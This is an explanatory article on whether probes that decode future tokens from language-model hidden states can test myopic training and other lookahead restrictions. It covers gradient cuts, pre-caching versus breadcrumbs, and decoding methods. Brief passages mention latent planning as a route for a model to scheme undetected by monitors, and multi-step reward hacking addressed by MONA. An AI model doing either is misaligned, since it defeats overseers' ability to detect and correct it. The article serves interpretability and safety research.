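# Probing hidden states for future tokens as a test of lookahead restrictions in language models

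## What hidden states can reveal about upcoming text

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The internal vectors it computes along the way, called hidden states, often contain more information than these probabilities, and an observer can sometimes use them to guess words the model will write several steps later. *Future Lens* (2023), an early study of this effect, tried to decode short runs of upcoming text from a single hidden state and found the information there "to some degree". Its decoders predicted the token after the next one better than a baseline that relies only on which tokens tend to follow which.

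A lookahead restriction is any change to training or architecture meant to stop a model from preparing for later tokens. The main example is myopic training, which blocks the learning signal that normally runs from later positions in a text back to earlier ones. Trying to decode future words from the model's hidden states seems a natural way to check whether the restriction worked. However, finding those words is much weaker evidence that it failed than it appears to be.

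Researchers have practical reasons to study lookahead restrictions. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) proposed a myopic training scheme and hypothesized that the resulting models may be safer or easier to interpret, since all their computation at each position would serve the immediate next token. Their multiplication experiments also suggested that myopic models may be unable to use filler tokens, which are meaningless tokens that give an ordinary model more computation before it answers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) worry that a model that plans without writing the plan down could scheme, or pursue a secret goal, without leaving any sign in its output for a monitor to detect. They found little complex planning in the Qwen-3 models they examined, which had up to 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew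 with model size.

### How a transformer carries information forward

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token of the text so far into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token position after one layer is a hidden state, also called an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe each layer as an addition:

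new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Because every layer adds to the hidden state, information from an early layer can persist to the last one. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that transforms each position separately. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention unit, or head, computes a query, a key and a value for every position. It compares the current position's query with the keys at other positions, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds the other positions' values, scaled by these weights, to the current hidden state.

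In a language model that generates text, a mask limits attention to the current position and earlier ones. Each hidden state therefore depends only on the text up to its position, and any information it carries about later tokens is a prediction. After the last layer, the model converts the final position's hidden state into a score for each token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software running the model then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

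Wu and colleagues point out that a transformer spends a fixed amount of processing on each token, so a difficult prediction may need more work than one position can supply. The model can do part of that work at an earlier position and store the result in the hidden state there, which later positions can access through attention. Wu and colleagues call this pre-caching, meaning that the model computes features because they will help later predictions, even if they don't help the current one. Under their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, the features that help the current prediction also happen to help later ones. In both cases, the hidden states contain information about future tokens.

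### Reading a hidden state with a probe

The usual instrument for looking inside is a probe, a small model that someone trains to predict a property from another model's hidden states. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, calls the basic idea simple and describes its use on a wide variety of models and properties. Here the property is a later token. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use the plainest version, a linear probe:

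f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

The vector h is a hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and b is a vector of offsets. Wh + b gives every token a score, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average over the examples of the negative log probability that the probe gave to the correct token. The language model stays fixed.

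The look-ahead distance, k, is the number of tokens from the position being read to the token being predicted, so k = 1 is the next token. A later token is decodable at distance k if a probe can predict it from the hidden state, whether or not the model uses the information.

To test how far ahead ordinary text can be decoded, Ma and Rui sampled 1,200 sequences from The Pile, a large text collection, and had three models continue them. They trained a separate probe for each layer and each distance k on 1,000 of the sequences and tested it on the other 200. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at k = 8 it was no better than a baseline that uses only token frequencies. This suggests that simple probes can decode only a handful of tokens ahead in running prose. The result is a lower bound on what the hidden states contain, because probes trained on so few sequences may miss information that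 better ones would find.

### Incentive, information and use

A lookahead restriction can promise three different things, and a test that suits one promise may have no bearing on another.

A lookahead restriction may be meant to remove a model's incentive to prepare for later tokens. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) note in *LightMTP* that standard training gives an explicit signal only for the immediate next token. But the loss at a later position, which is the penalty for a poor prediction there, also adjusts the earlier computations that the position used through attention, so training indirectly rewards earlier positions for helping later predictions. Myopic training blocks this indirect signal. Because this is a property of the training procedure, an engineer can verify it by checking the gradients, without a probe.

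A lookahead restriction may be meant to remove information about later tokens from hidden states, except what an observer could infer from the text itself. Probes directly test whether it does.

A lookahead restriction may instead be meant to stop the model from using information about later tokens when it generates them, even though its hidden states might still contain that information. Testing this requires an intervention that alters the hidden state to see whether the later output changes.

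In real models, these properties do not always occur together. Wu and colleagues trained language models myopically, so training did not reward preparing for later positions, yet those positions still drew heavily on earlier hidden states. By contrast, Ma and Rui found that several models writing rhyming couplets held decodable information about the coming rhyme at the line break, but wrote almost the same rhymes when given a different hidden state there.

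Giving a model an incentive to predict further ahead does seem to add information about later tokens to its hidden states. Czinczoll and colleagues trained models of about 1.5 billion parameters, some with the ordinary objective alone and some with an extra objective that rewards predicting several tokens or hidden states ahead. Linear probes on the last layer generally predicted tokens at k = 2 and beyond more accurately in the models with the extra objective, though next-token prediction was somewhat worse. The researchers expected this because the extra objective acts directly on the layer that the probes read. Removing the incentive need not lower decodability, however, as a short calculation shows.

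### Decoding the future without any planning

Take a text made of only two tokens, A and B. Each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. Let p(k) be the probability that the token k steps ahead is the same as the current one. One more step preserves a match with probability 0.9 and restores a lost match with probability 0.1, so

p(k+1) = 0.9 p(k) + 0.1 (1 − p(k)) = 0.1 + 0.8 p(k)

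Starting from p(0) = 1, this works out to

p(k) = 0.5 (1 + 0.8^k)

Guessing the current token again is therefore right 90% of the time for the next token and more than half the time for the token eight positions ahead. The table also includes a chain that repeats its token with probability 0.99 and a sequence that counts up in twos.

| Look-ahead distance k | Chain that repeats with probability 0.9 | Chain that repeats with probability 0.99 | Counting 0, 2, 4, 6 |
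|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 98% | 100% |
| 4 | 70% | 96% | 100% |
| 8 | 58% | 93% | 100% |

Suppose someone trains a model on the first chain under a perfect lookahead restriction, so that it has no incentive to prepare for later tokens. To predict the next token well, the model still has to encode whether the current token is A or B. A probe that reads this fact from the hidden state will score 82% at k = 2 and 70% at k = 4, even though the model has prepared nothing. A stricter restriction could not remove this information, because the same fact predicts the tokens at k = 1 and k = 4, and without it the model could predict the next token no better than chance.

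An observer who saw only the last visible token would do exactly as well as the probe. The gain over baseline (the probe's accuracy minus the best accuracy available from the visible text alone) is zero at every distance.

The counting column comes from an example by Hanna and Ameisen. If a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could likely predict many of its future tokens, because each number determines all the later ones, even though the task needs no planning. Comparing the columns also shows that the distance at which decoding fails can be a property of the text. The stickier chain can be decoded much further ahead than the first chain, although a model trained on it plans no more than a model trained on the first.

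Real text is less regular, but the same reasoning applies to a wide class of processes. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on data from hidden Markov models, which move between a few unseen states and emit a token at each move. The best possible predictor of such data keeps a belief state, a probability for each unseen state, and updates it after every token. The belief state determines the probabilities of the next token and of every longer continuation. Shai and colleagues closely recovered the correct belief states using a linear map from the transformers' hidden states, although they had trained the transformers only to predict the next token.

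One of their processes emits two random bits and then a third bit that depends on whether the first two differ. Some of its belief states give the same odds for the next token but different odds for later ones. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but poorly matched distances between next-token odds (0.31). *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025), a follow-up, draws the strong conclusion that a transformer minimizing next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the entire future.

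"Must" is probably too strong, because later positions in a transformer can look back at the original tokens through attention, so a position can in principle discard information it doesn't need to predict its own next token. The three-bit process has such information, while the two-state chain has none. Since these transformers had ordinary training, this extra information may be the kind that a lookahead restriction would remove. A probe result on a restricted model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two processes the text resembles.

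### What planning requires beyond decodability

*ParaScopes* (2025) does not separate the two ideas. It adopts a "decodability hypothesis", which tests for planning by measuring how much of the upcoming text can be read from a model's activations and leaves the mechanism open. It recovered information equivalent to five or more tokens of future context from small models and counts this as evidence of limited planning. This approach works for monitoring, where the aim is to forecast what a model will write, but it cannot test a restriction, because the two-state chain would pass.

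Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, the model holds a representation of a later word or concept, and that representation causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits the word. In their example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" plans backward if an internal representation of "accountant" makes it write "an" where it would otherwise have written "a". *What's the plan?* (2026), a study of 23 open models, likewise counts planning as successful only if it is both forward and backward. From here on, "planning" means meeting both conditions.

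The second condition excludes some cases that meet the first. Given "The capital of Texas is", a model may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. The information is then decodable and the model uses it. But "is" would very likely have come next whatever the capital was, so the words before the answer were not chosen to fit it.

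Hanna and Ameisen also tested how far a good probe score can mislead. They revisited an experiment by Dong and colleagues, who had treated successful probing as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They then trained a probe to predict which of the four most common animals would appear, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. On Llama-3 8B, the probe reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in nearly every layer. Probes on two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the rest did worse.

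They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the hidden states at the last token of one prompt into the run of the other, at every layer. If the model relied on what the probe had found there, the animal should have changed to match. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the original animal still appeared. The generated sentences were consistent with this result, since a phrase like "a small, curious" fits many other animals as well as it fits a fox. The intervention covered only one position, so a model might still have used clues stored earlier in the prompt. At the position the probe read, though, the animal was decodable, but the model mostly did not depend on that information.

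## What myopic training removes and what it leaves

The gradient measures how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. After every batch of text, the training software uses it to move each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Myopic training leaves the architecture unchanged but deletes part of the gradient. Wu and colleagues define that part by sorting the gradient according to which position did a computation and which position's loss it affected.

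### The gradient as a double sum

A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so its gradient mixes together everything those weights did along the text. Suppose instead that each position i had its own copy of the weights. Write g(i→j) for the gradient of the loss at position j with respect to the copy at position i. If j comes before i, this term is zero, because the attention mask stops anything computed at i from reaching j. Once the copies are equal again, the chain rule gives the gradient for a text of n positions:

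total gradient = Σ (i = 1 to n) Σ (j = i to n) g(i→j)

A text of three positions has six terms that can differ from zero.

| | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Loss at position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights used at position 1 | 1→1, kept | 1→2, dropped | 1→3, dropped |
| Weights used at position 2 | zero | 2→2, kept | 2→3, dropped |
| Weights used at position 3 | zero | zero | 3→3, kept |

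The three diagonal terms train each position to predict its own next token. Myopic training drops the other three, which train a position to compute things that help later positions. The term 1→3 covers two routes, since position 3 can attend to position 1 directly or to position 2, which has attended to position 1. Blocking the gradient at every attention link to an earlier hidden state stops it from flowing along either route.

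A text of 64 tokens has 2,080 such terms, and myopic training keeps only 64 of them, but it loses less of the training signal than this count suggests. Wu and colleagues measured the two parts of the gradient at successive training checkpoints of Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters, and found that the diagonal part was consistently larger than everything else combined.

The deletion affects only learning. When a myopically trained model generates text, it still attends to earlier positions and can use any information available there.

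### The myopia gap and the local myopia bonus

Simply asking for the weights with the lowest loss would not produce a myopic model, because that search also rewards weights for what they store at earlier positions. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the past from the present. Let L_i(a, b) be the loss at position i when weights a compute all the earlier positions and weights b compute position i. A set of weights m is myopic if

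m minimizes Σ_i L_i(m, b) over all choices of b

In other words, with the past fixed as m computed it, no other weights would predict the present better. The myopia gap compares the best such model with the best model of any kind:

myopia gap = lowest loss of any myopic model − lowest loss of any model

The gap cannot be negative. If it is near zero, the architecture can do almost as well on that data without any pre-caching, which is the breadcrumbs hypothesis. It says little about whether one particular unrestricted model pre-caches. For that, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus of a trained model w:

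local myopia bonus = max over b of Σ_i [L_i(w, w) − L_i(w, b)]

Here the original trained model still computes the hidden states for earlier positions, while a new set of weights that is not trained to help later predictions handles the current position. If the original model was giving up accuracy on the next token to prepare for later ones, the new weights should predict the next token noticeably better.

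The gap can be small even when the unrestricted model devotes considerable capacity to preparing for later predictions. If dropping all preparation improved current predictions by 0.5 and worsened later ones by 0.6, the gap would be only 0.1. The bonus therefore matters as a second measurement.

Wu and colleagues also prove that gradient descent on the diagonal terms alone converges to a myopic solution under strong assumptions. The loss must be smooth, so that its gradient cannot change arbitrarily fast, and strongly convex, which means bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. It must also be "forward-biased", which roughly means that changing the weights affects the loss more through the present computation than through the past. They find this plausible because the past influences the present only through attention. Under these assumptions, each update brings any two candidate sets of weights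 closer together, so training settles on one point, and convexity makes that point optimal for the present.

The loss of a real transformer is not convex, so the theorem explains why the method is sensible but does not guarantee that any actual run ends at a myopic solution. For the same reason, the gap measured in an experiment is between two trained models, either of which may be worse than the best possible model of its kind.

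### Where the code cuts the gradient

Information passes between positions only through attention, so the cut has to go there. When position i attends to an earlier position j, it uses a key and a value computed from the hidden state h_j by two weight matrices, W_K and W_V. Let stop(·) be an operation that leaves the numbers unchanged but lets no gradient through. Programmers usually call this detaching. Wu and colleagues detach the hidden state and then apply the weights:

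key = W_K stop(h_j), value = W_V stop(h_j)

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, build on this method but describe a later cut. They write that it is sufficient to stop gradients after computing the keys and values of earlier tokens:

key = stop(W_K h_j), value = stop(W_V h_j)

Both versions stop the gradient of the loss at position i from reaching the hidden state at position j. They differ in which weights that loss still updates.

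| Weights | Cut before W_K and W_V | Cut after W_K and W_V |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights at position i | Learn | Learn |
| W_K and W_V, as applied to position i itself | Learn | Learn |
| W_K and W_V, as applied to earlier positions | Learn | Do not learn |
| All weights that produced the earlier hidden states | Do not learn | Do not learn |

The disagreement is about which position the key and value weights belong to. Wu and colleagues explicitly treat them as part of the position doing the reading, so a later loss that adjusts them counts as a diagonal term. If the weights belong to the position being read instead, the same adjustment is off-diagonal and myopic training would have to remove it.

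The choice of cut affects what the model can learn. With the earlier cut, it can learn to extract useful information from past hidden states, but not to put that information there. With the later cut, W_K and W_V are trained only through positions attending to themselves. The query weights can adapt to the resulting keys, but the model gets no training signal to make keys easy to find or to include information in values that is useful at later positions. A model trained this way may have a higher loss partly because it is worse at extracting information from past hidden states. Attributing the whole difference in loss to missing preparation would then overestimate pre-caching.

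The earlier cut also has a weakness, because a later loss can still slightly change what earlier positions store when it adjusts W_V. This is only a side effect of sharing weights: each position uses the same W_V when it attends to itself, and the result goes into its next hidden state.

Some training methods detach caches even though they weren't designed to restrict lookahead. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026) describes an existing method for training models that generate long videos piece by piece. The method detaches the stored keys and values of earlier pieces, so later losses can train the computation that reads them but not the computation that wrote them. This corresponds to the later cut, and a language model trained with a similar cache would be partly myopic even if its developers didn't intend it.

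An engineer can check the gradients directly by running a text through the model, backpropagating the loss at a single position j, and inspecting the gradient at the hidden states of earlier positions. This gradient should be exactly zero at every layer. The same procedure should give nonzero values on the unrestricted model, which shows that the check can detect a leak. Both cuts pass this check, so the engineer also has to inspect the gradient of W_K and W_V to learn which cut the code uses.

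Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, offer a graded version of this check. For the weights used at position i, they divide the size of the gradient from the loss k positions later by the size of the gradient from the loss at i itself:

r(k) = ‖g(i→i+k)‖ / ‖g(i→i)‖

They averaged this ratio over 8,000 examples for distances k up to 512. In a myopic model it should be zero for every k of 1 or more, provided the calculation assigns W_K and W_V to the same position as the training code does. Such a check covers only the run it examines, so it cannot show how a checkpoint was trained before the block began or what a later stage of training will reward.

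### What blocking the gradient cost

Wu and colleagues built a task to test whether transformers pre-cache when they need to. At each position, the model receives a random number x and must output a target. With probability p, the target is the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and otherwise it is the current x. Computing sin(10x) never helps at the position where x appears. But if a two-layer model computes and stores one sine at each position, it only has to add ten numbers later instead of computing ten sines at once.

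With p = 0.3, the unrestricted model reached a normalized loss of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03. A model that always outputs zero would score 1.26. Even at p = 0.01, when about 90% of the sines are never needed, the loss was 0.096 for the unrestricted model and 1.10 for the myopic one. Ordinary training can teach a transformer to compute values in advance even when it probably won't need them, and myopic training removes most of that ability.

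The same effect appeared in multiplication, but it was milder. The unrestricted model got 99% of four-digit by eight-digit products exactly right, and the myopic model got 26%. When Wu and colleagues padded five-digit inputs to ten digits with filler zeros, the myopic model's accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products fell from 39% to 5%, while the unrestricted model's rose to 99%.

The results were different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from random initialization on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. They also trained a local myopic model, which receives its past hidden states from the trained unrestricted model, and a model with all information from the past zeroed out.

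| Model | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | 3.26 |
| Past zeroed out | 5.33 |

Access to the past lowers the loss by 2.05, from 5.33 to 3.28. The myopic model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, or about 94%, although its training never rewarded earlier positions for helping later ones. The local myopic model beat the unrestricted one by only 0.02, so the unrestricted model seems to sacrifice very little accuracy on the next token to help with later ones. This figure may understate the bonus, which is defined using the best possible replacement weights, because training may not have found them. Both results fit breadcrumbs better than pre-caching, as Wu and colleagues also conclude.

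On a long sample from a collection of books, the myopic model did slightly better than the unrestricted one near the beginning but fell behind as the context grew. Its overall loss was 4.77, against 4.67 for the unrestricted model. Wu and colleagues suggest that the effect of losing pre-caching may compound, because later positions have less precomputed information to use.

In *distillation of do language models plan for future tokens* (2024), a summary of the work on the forum LessWrong, a reviewer objected that the myopic model might learn more slowly and have needed more training. One of the researchers replied that training both models for the same number of steps was the fairest comparison they could find, and that any such handicap would only strengthen the case that GPT-2 pre-caches little. The reply is convincing for GPT-2, where the gap is small. It is less convincing for larger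 models, where slower learning and a need for pre-caching would each widen the gap.

To test larger models, Wu and colleagues used Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained each size both normally and myopically on 10 million sequences of 64 tokens. The gap in loss between the two versions increased with size from the 70-million-parameter model upward, and they concluded that pre-caching becomes "non-negligible" in models such as Pythia 2.8B.

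This result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 comparison. The Pythia runs started from ordinarily trained checkpoints because 10 million sequences were too few to train the larger models from scratch. The models could therefore have learned pre-cached features before myopic training began. The measured gap may be too small if some of those features survived, or too large if myopic training broke existing circuits and ended before replacements could form.

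Wu and colleagues also used batches of 512 sequences for the 70-million-parameter model and 64 for the largest, so the smaller model received about 20,000 updates and the largest about 156,000. Although they used a somewhat lower learning rate for the largest model, part of the trend could come from larger models having more updates in which to drift from their starting points. All these models are also far smaller than the leading models of 2026, and extending the trend to those would be guesswork.

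Rofin and colleagues found a much larger loss gap in four-layer transformers, which are much smaller than GPT-2. They trained the models on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, with ten random seeds. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76 compared with 0.12 for GPT-2. They conclude that the task requires pre-caching.

This fits poorly with the idea that small models barely pre-cache. The stricter cut they describe may explain some of the difference, as may the short training (1,000 steps) or the model's small hidden states (128 numbers). No experiment has yet varied these factors one at a time, so for now a myopia gap is best read as a property of a particular model, dataset and implementation rather than a measure of how much language models in general prepare for future tokens.

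### Three ways a feature can arise

The double sum describes the gradient as a whole. Anyone probing a single hidden state wants to know how a feature came to be in that state. Rofin and colleagues answer this by choosing one hidden state h, at position i and some layer, and comparing the gradient with and without a block at h. Let ∇L_j be the gradient of the loss at position j, and let ∇L_j[h blocked] be the same gradient when nothing can flow back through h. They then define

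direct learning = ∇L_i − ∇L_i[h blocked]

pre-caching = Σ (j ≠ i) (∇L_j − ∇L_j[h blocked])

circuit sharing = Σ (all j) ∇L_j[h blocked]

Direct learning, pre-caching and circuit sharing always sum to the full gradient, because the blocked terms cancel. Direct learning trains h to help predict the next token, and pre-caching trains it to help at later positions. Circuit sharing is the part of the gradient that bypasses h. It still affects h, because the weights it adjusts are also used to compute h.

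A toy task demonstrates circuit sharing. The model reads ten random tokens from a vocabulary of three, then must repeatedly output whichever token appeared most often. A running tally doesn't help predict the first ten tokens, since each is random, but it does help once the answers begin. Because every position uses the same weights, a model that learns to tally in the second half will tend to tally in the first half too. Myopically trained models solved this task with 100% accuracy. An observer reading the tally from the fifth hidden state could make a fair guess at a token many positions ahead, even though training never rewarded that position for preparing it.

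Even with shared weights, myopic training cannot teach a model a feature that never helps predict the next token at any position. In a harder version of the task, the model must output the token that most often came after the letter A. In the natural solution, the first layer marks each position whose preceding token was A, and the second layer finds the marked positions and counts the tokens there. The marks alone do not help predict the next token at any position. Ordinary models reached at least 99% accuracy on the first answer, while myopic models stayed at 76%.

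Rofin and colleagues also measured how much each part of the gradient contributes to a feature in an ordinary model. They trained a transformer on random legal games of Othello and used probes to find the directions in its hidden states that represent each square. Then they repeated the training exactly and recorded how far each part of the gradient moved the hidden states towards that final representation. Only some squares affect which moves are legal next, so the researchers could separate features that help predict the next token from features that do not. The table gives 95% confidence intervals for each part's total contribution, where positive values mean the part helped build the feature.

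| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-caching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

For squares with no bearing on the next move, direct learning had no clear effect, pre-caching had a small one and circuit sharing had the largest. Myopic training removes the pre-caching effect and also part of the circuit-sharing effect. This is because circuit sharing is defined relative to one hidden state, so it includes pre-caching signals that pass through all the others. The part of circuit sharing that survives comes from positions where the feature helps with the immediate prediction. The figures come from a single training run, and the myopic Othello model trained less stably than the ordinary one and never matched it.

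If most features that predict later tokens came from pre-caching, a working block should still make those tokens much harder to decode. Evidence from a larger model points the other way. Rofin and colleagues took about 14,500 features from Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and removed them one at a time. For each feature they computed

Q = total change in later predictions / change in the next prediction

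A high Q suggests that the model learned the feature mainly because it helps predict later tokens. The researchers also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five positions further ahead from the same layer, and measured how strongly each map relied on each feature's direction. Features with a high Q tended to contribute less to these maps. They call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

"Strong" may be an overstatement, since Q is an approximation that holds only near the end of training and a linear map can miss information in other forms. Still, the result makes it unlikely that pre-caching is the main source of the information a simple probe picks up. The features with the most extreme values of Q, both high and low, were disproportionately related to code and formal structure, so a lookahead restriction may remove the most in text of that kind.

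### What a perfect block leaves behind

Even if an engineer applies the block from the first step of training and the gradient check finds no leak, the hidden states should still contain a good deal of information about later tokens.

The hidden states of a myopically trained model contain much of the text so far, so a probe can recover part of what that text implies about future tokens, as with the two-state chain.

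The hidden states also contain the model's prediction of the next token and the features behind it. If a model expects "New" after "She moved to", "York" is a reasonable guess for the token after that. Topic, grammar, the speaker's identity and the stage a story has reached all help predict the next word and remain relevant for many words afterwards. In the TinyStories experiment, the myopic models represented parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the ordinary ones did.

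Because of circuit sharing, a model also computes some features at positions where they don't help predict the next token, since they do help at other positions. A probe can pick up these features, and their number depends on the training data. If a pattern sometimes helps predict the next token and sometimes only helps predict later ones, even a myopic model will learn to compute it every time.

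The block should remove features that, wherever they occur, help only with later predictions, such as the sines in the synthetic task and the markers in the harder counting task. Myopic training doesn't reward learning these features. Traces of them can still appear by accident, because a network that computes many random combinations of its inputs will compute some useful ones. If the restriction starts from an ordinary checkpoint, more than traces can remain, because pre-cached features from the earlier training may persist until something else overwrites them.

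### Restrictions that work differently

Monea and colleagues address the conflict between present and future differently. They divide the gradient as Wu and colleagues do, but they keep both parts and give each its own hidden states. Their transformer inserts a special prediction token after every ordinary token. It predicts the next token only at the inserted positions, which later positions can no longer access after 64 tokens. The ordinary positions stay accessible throughout, so they receive most of the gradient from distant losses.

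The design lowered validation loss at all five sizes tested, from 53 million to 1.68 billion parameters, and the improvement over a standard transformer grew with size from 0.042 to 0.068. Monea and colleagues take this as evidence that predicting and preparing compete when they share a hidden state. But the inserted tokens also give the model extra computation, and a control with the same extra computation but no separation of roles achieved much of the gain. Separating the roles lowered loss by only about 0.02 more than this control did, and that difference did not grow with size. It is close to the local myopia bonus Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2, but the experiments are so different that the agreement could be a coincidence. On this evidence, the competition is real but small, and the growth with scale seems to come mostly from the added computation.

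This architecture encourages preparation at the ordinary positions, so it is not a lookahead restriction, but it could still help calibrate a probe. If decodable later tokens come mainly from pre-caching, a probe should find more of them at the ordinary positions than at the inserted ones. If they are mainly breadcrumbs, it should find similar numbers at both.

Some methods block gradients between groups of layers, which has little to do with lookahead. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) divides a transformer's layers into blocks, gives each block its own loss and stops gradients from crossing between them. Within a block, a loss at a later position can still send gradients through attention to earlier positions, so the model can learn to pre-cache there. A developer's description of such training as "local" therefore doesn't mean that it restricts lookahead.

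"Myopic" has another meaning in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive many steps later. This can teach an agent multi-step reward hacking, in which early actions set up a high score that the designers did not intend. Farquhar and colleagues propose a remedy in *MONA* (2025). Training optimizes each action only for what it earns at that step:

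reward for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can still learn far-sighted behavior, but it learns this from the overseer's judgment rather than from trial and error over long sequences. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent may still exploit its reward within a single step, which they consider an easier problem.

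This method measures the horizon in actions. A language model agent's single action may be an entire message or program, hundreds of tokens long, and the method allows any amount of planning within it. A probe that predicts the next few tokens therefore does not test the restriction, because it could succeed or fail whether or not the agent sets up a hack across several actions. A relevant test would look for actions that make sense only because of a later reward and that the overseer would not have approved.

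Blocking gradients through attention also doesn't prevent this kind of planning. In next-token training, the text is fixed in advance, so a model can't reduce its loss by choosing words that make later ones easier to predict. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model writes the text, and a reward for the finished result adjusts the probability of every token without passing back through attention from later tokens. A developer could keep the block in place during later reinforcement learning, pass the gradient check at every layer, and still train the model to choose early words for the sake of later ones.

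## Methods for decoding upcoming tokens

A gradient check shows what training rewarded, but not what information ended up in the hidden states. Testing for that information requires a decoder, which predicts upcoming text from a hidden state. The simplest decoders apply a single matrix, and the most elaborate require training a pair of language models. A more elaborate decoder can extract more information, but it also does more of the computation needed to predict the later token, so its success is weaker evidence that the model had already computed that token.

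### Lenses for the next token

The matrix that turns a model's last hidden state into token scores, or logits, is called the unembedding matrix, W_U. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to a hidden state h from an earlier layer:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

Here norm is the rescaling that the model performs before its final step. The method requires no training and only one matrix multiplication. It assumes that every layer stores information in the same coordinates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) finds this assumption reasonable in late layers but much less so in early ones.

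The tuned lens, from 2023, adds a linear map for each layer, trained so that the output matches the model's final prediction. Training requires sample text but no human labels, because the model's final prediction is the target.

Both lenses decode the token at k = 1. If one succeeds, the model's next token is already decodable at that layer, as expected of a competent model with or without a lookahead restriction. Testing a restriction requires decoding tokens at later positions.

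### Linear maps to later tokens

In *Future Lens*, Koyena Pal and colleagues decoded upcoming tokens from the hidden states of GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. Models have changed so much since then that the accuracy figures are mostly of historical interest, but the four decoders they compared still illustrate the main options. The paper counts distance from the next token, so its N = 1 is k = 2 here.

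The running example is "Madison Square Garden is located in", which the model continues with "New York City". Counting from the hidden state at "in", "New" is at k = 1, "York" at k = 2 and "City" at k = 3.

The first decoder maps the hidden state directly to a score for every token:

scores at distance k = A_k h

The second predicts the hidden state that the model will hold in its last layer when it is about to write the token at distance k. It then applies the model's own unembedding step:

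predicted later state = B_k h

In both cases, the training target is GPT-J's own prediction at the later position, after the model has generated the tokens in between. The decoder therefore learns to predict what the model will write, which may differ from how the original text continued.

Pal and colleagues trained a separate map of each kind for each of the 28 layers and four distances, using 100,000 token positions from The Pile. A hidden state in GPT-J has 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,400 tokens, so one matrix A_k contains about 206 million weights and one matrix B_k about 17 million. Training them still takes fairly little compute, because the language model processes the text only once to supply the hidden states and targets.

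Neither decoder receives any other token. If one succeeds on new text, the later token can be predicted from weighted sums of the numbers in that hidden state. The two decoders performed similarly, except that the second did slightly better in the last layers.

### Transplanting a hidden state into another prompt

The third decoder uses the language model itself to interpret the hidden state. The researcher runs the Madison Square Garden prompt and saves the hidden state at "in" after some layer. The saved state then replaces the one at the same layer on the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about". If the model now outputs "New York City", the saved state must have carried information about that phrase, since nothing else in the new prompt suggests it.

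This method requires no training and only one extra run of the model per reading, but a failure is hard to interpret. Pal and colleagues, who tried four prompts, point out that the information may be present but not prominent enough to affect the new text, and that some prompts work better than others.

The fourth decoder replaces the ordinary words of the prompt with ten trained vectors, known as a soft prompt. Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts these vectors to minimize the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the prediction after the transplant and the original prediction. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. Pal and colleagues trained one soft prompt per layer on 10,000 token positions. Each soft prompt has only about 41,000 numbers to learn, but every training step runs the 6-billion-parameter model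 and sends gradients back through it.

Results at layer 14 are reported separately for texts with a short last token and texts with a long one. Weighting the two groups by their share of the test set gives approximate overall accuracies at k = 2.

| Decoder | Weights trained for one layer | Later tokens supplied at k = 2 | Accuracy at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to vocabulary | 206 million | None | 25% |
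| Linear map to later hidden state | 17 million | None | 25% |
| Fixed prompt | None | The next token | 20% |
| Learned prompt | 41,000 | The next token | 49% |
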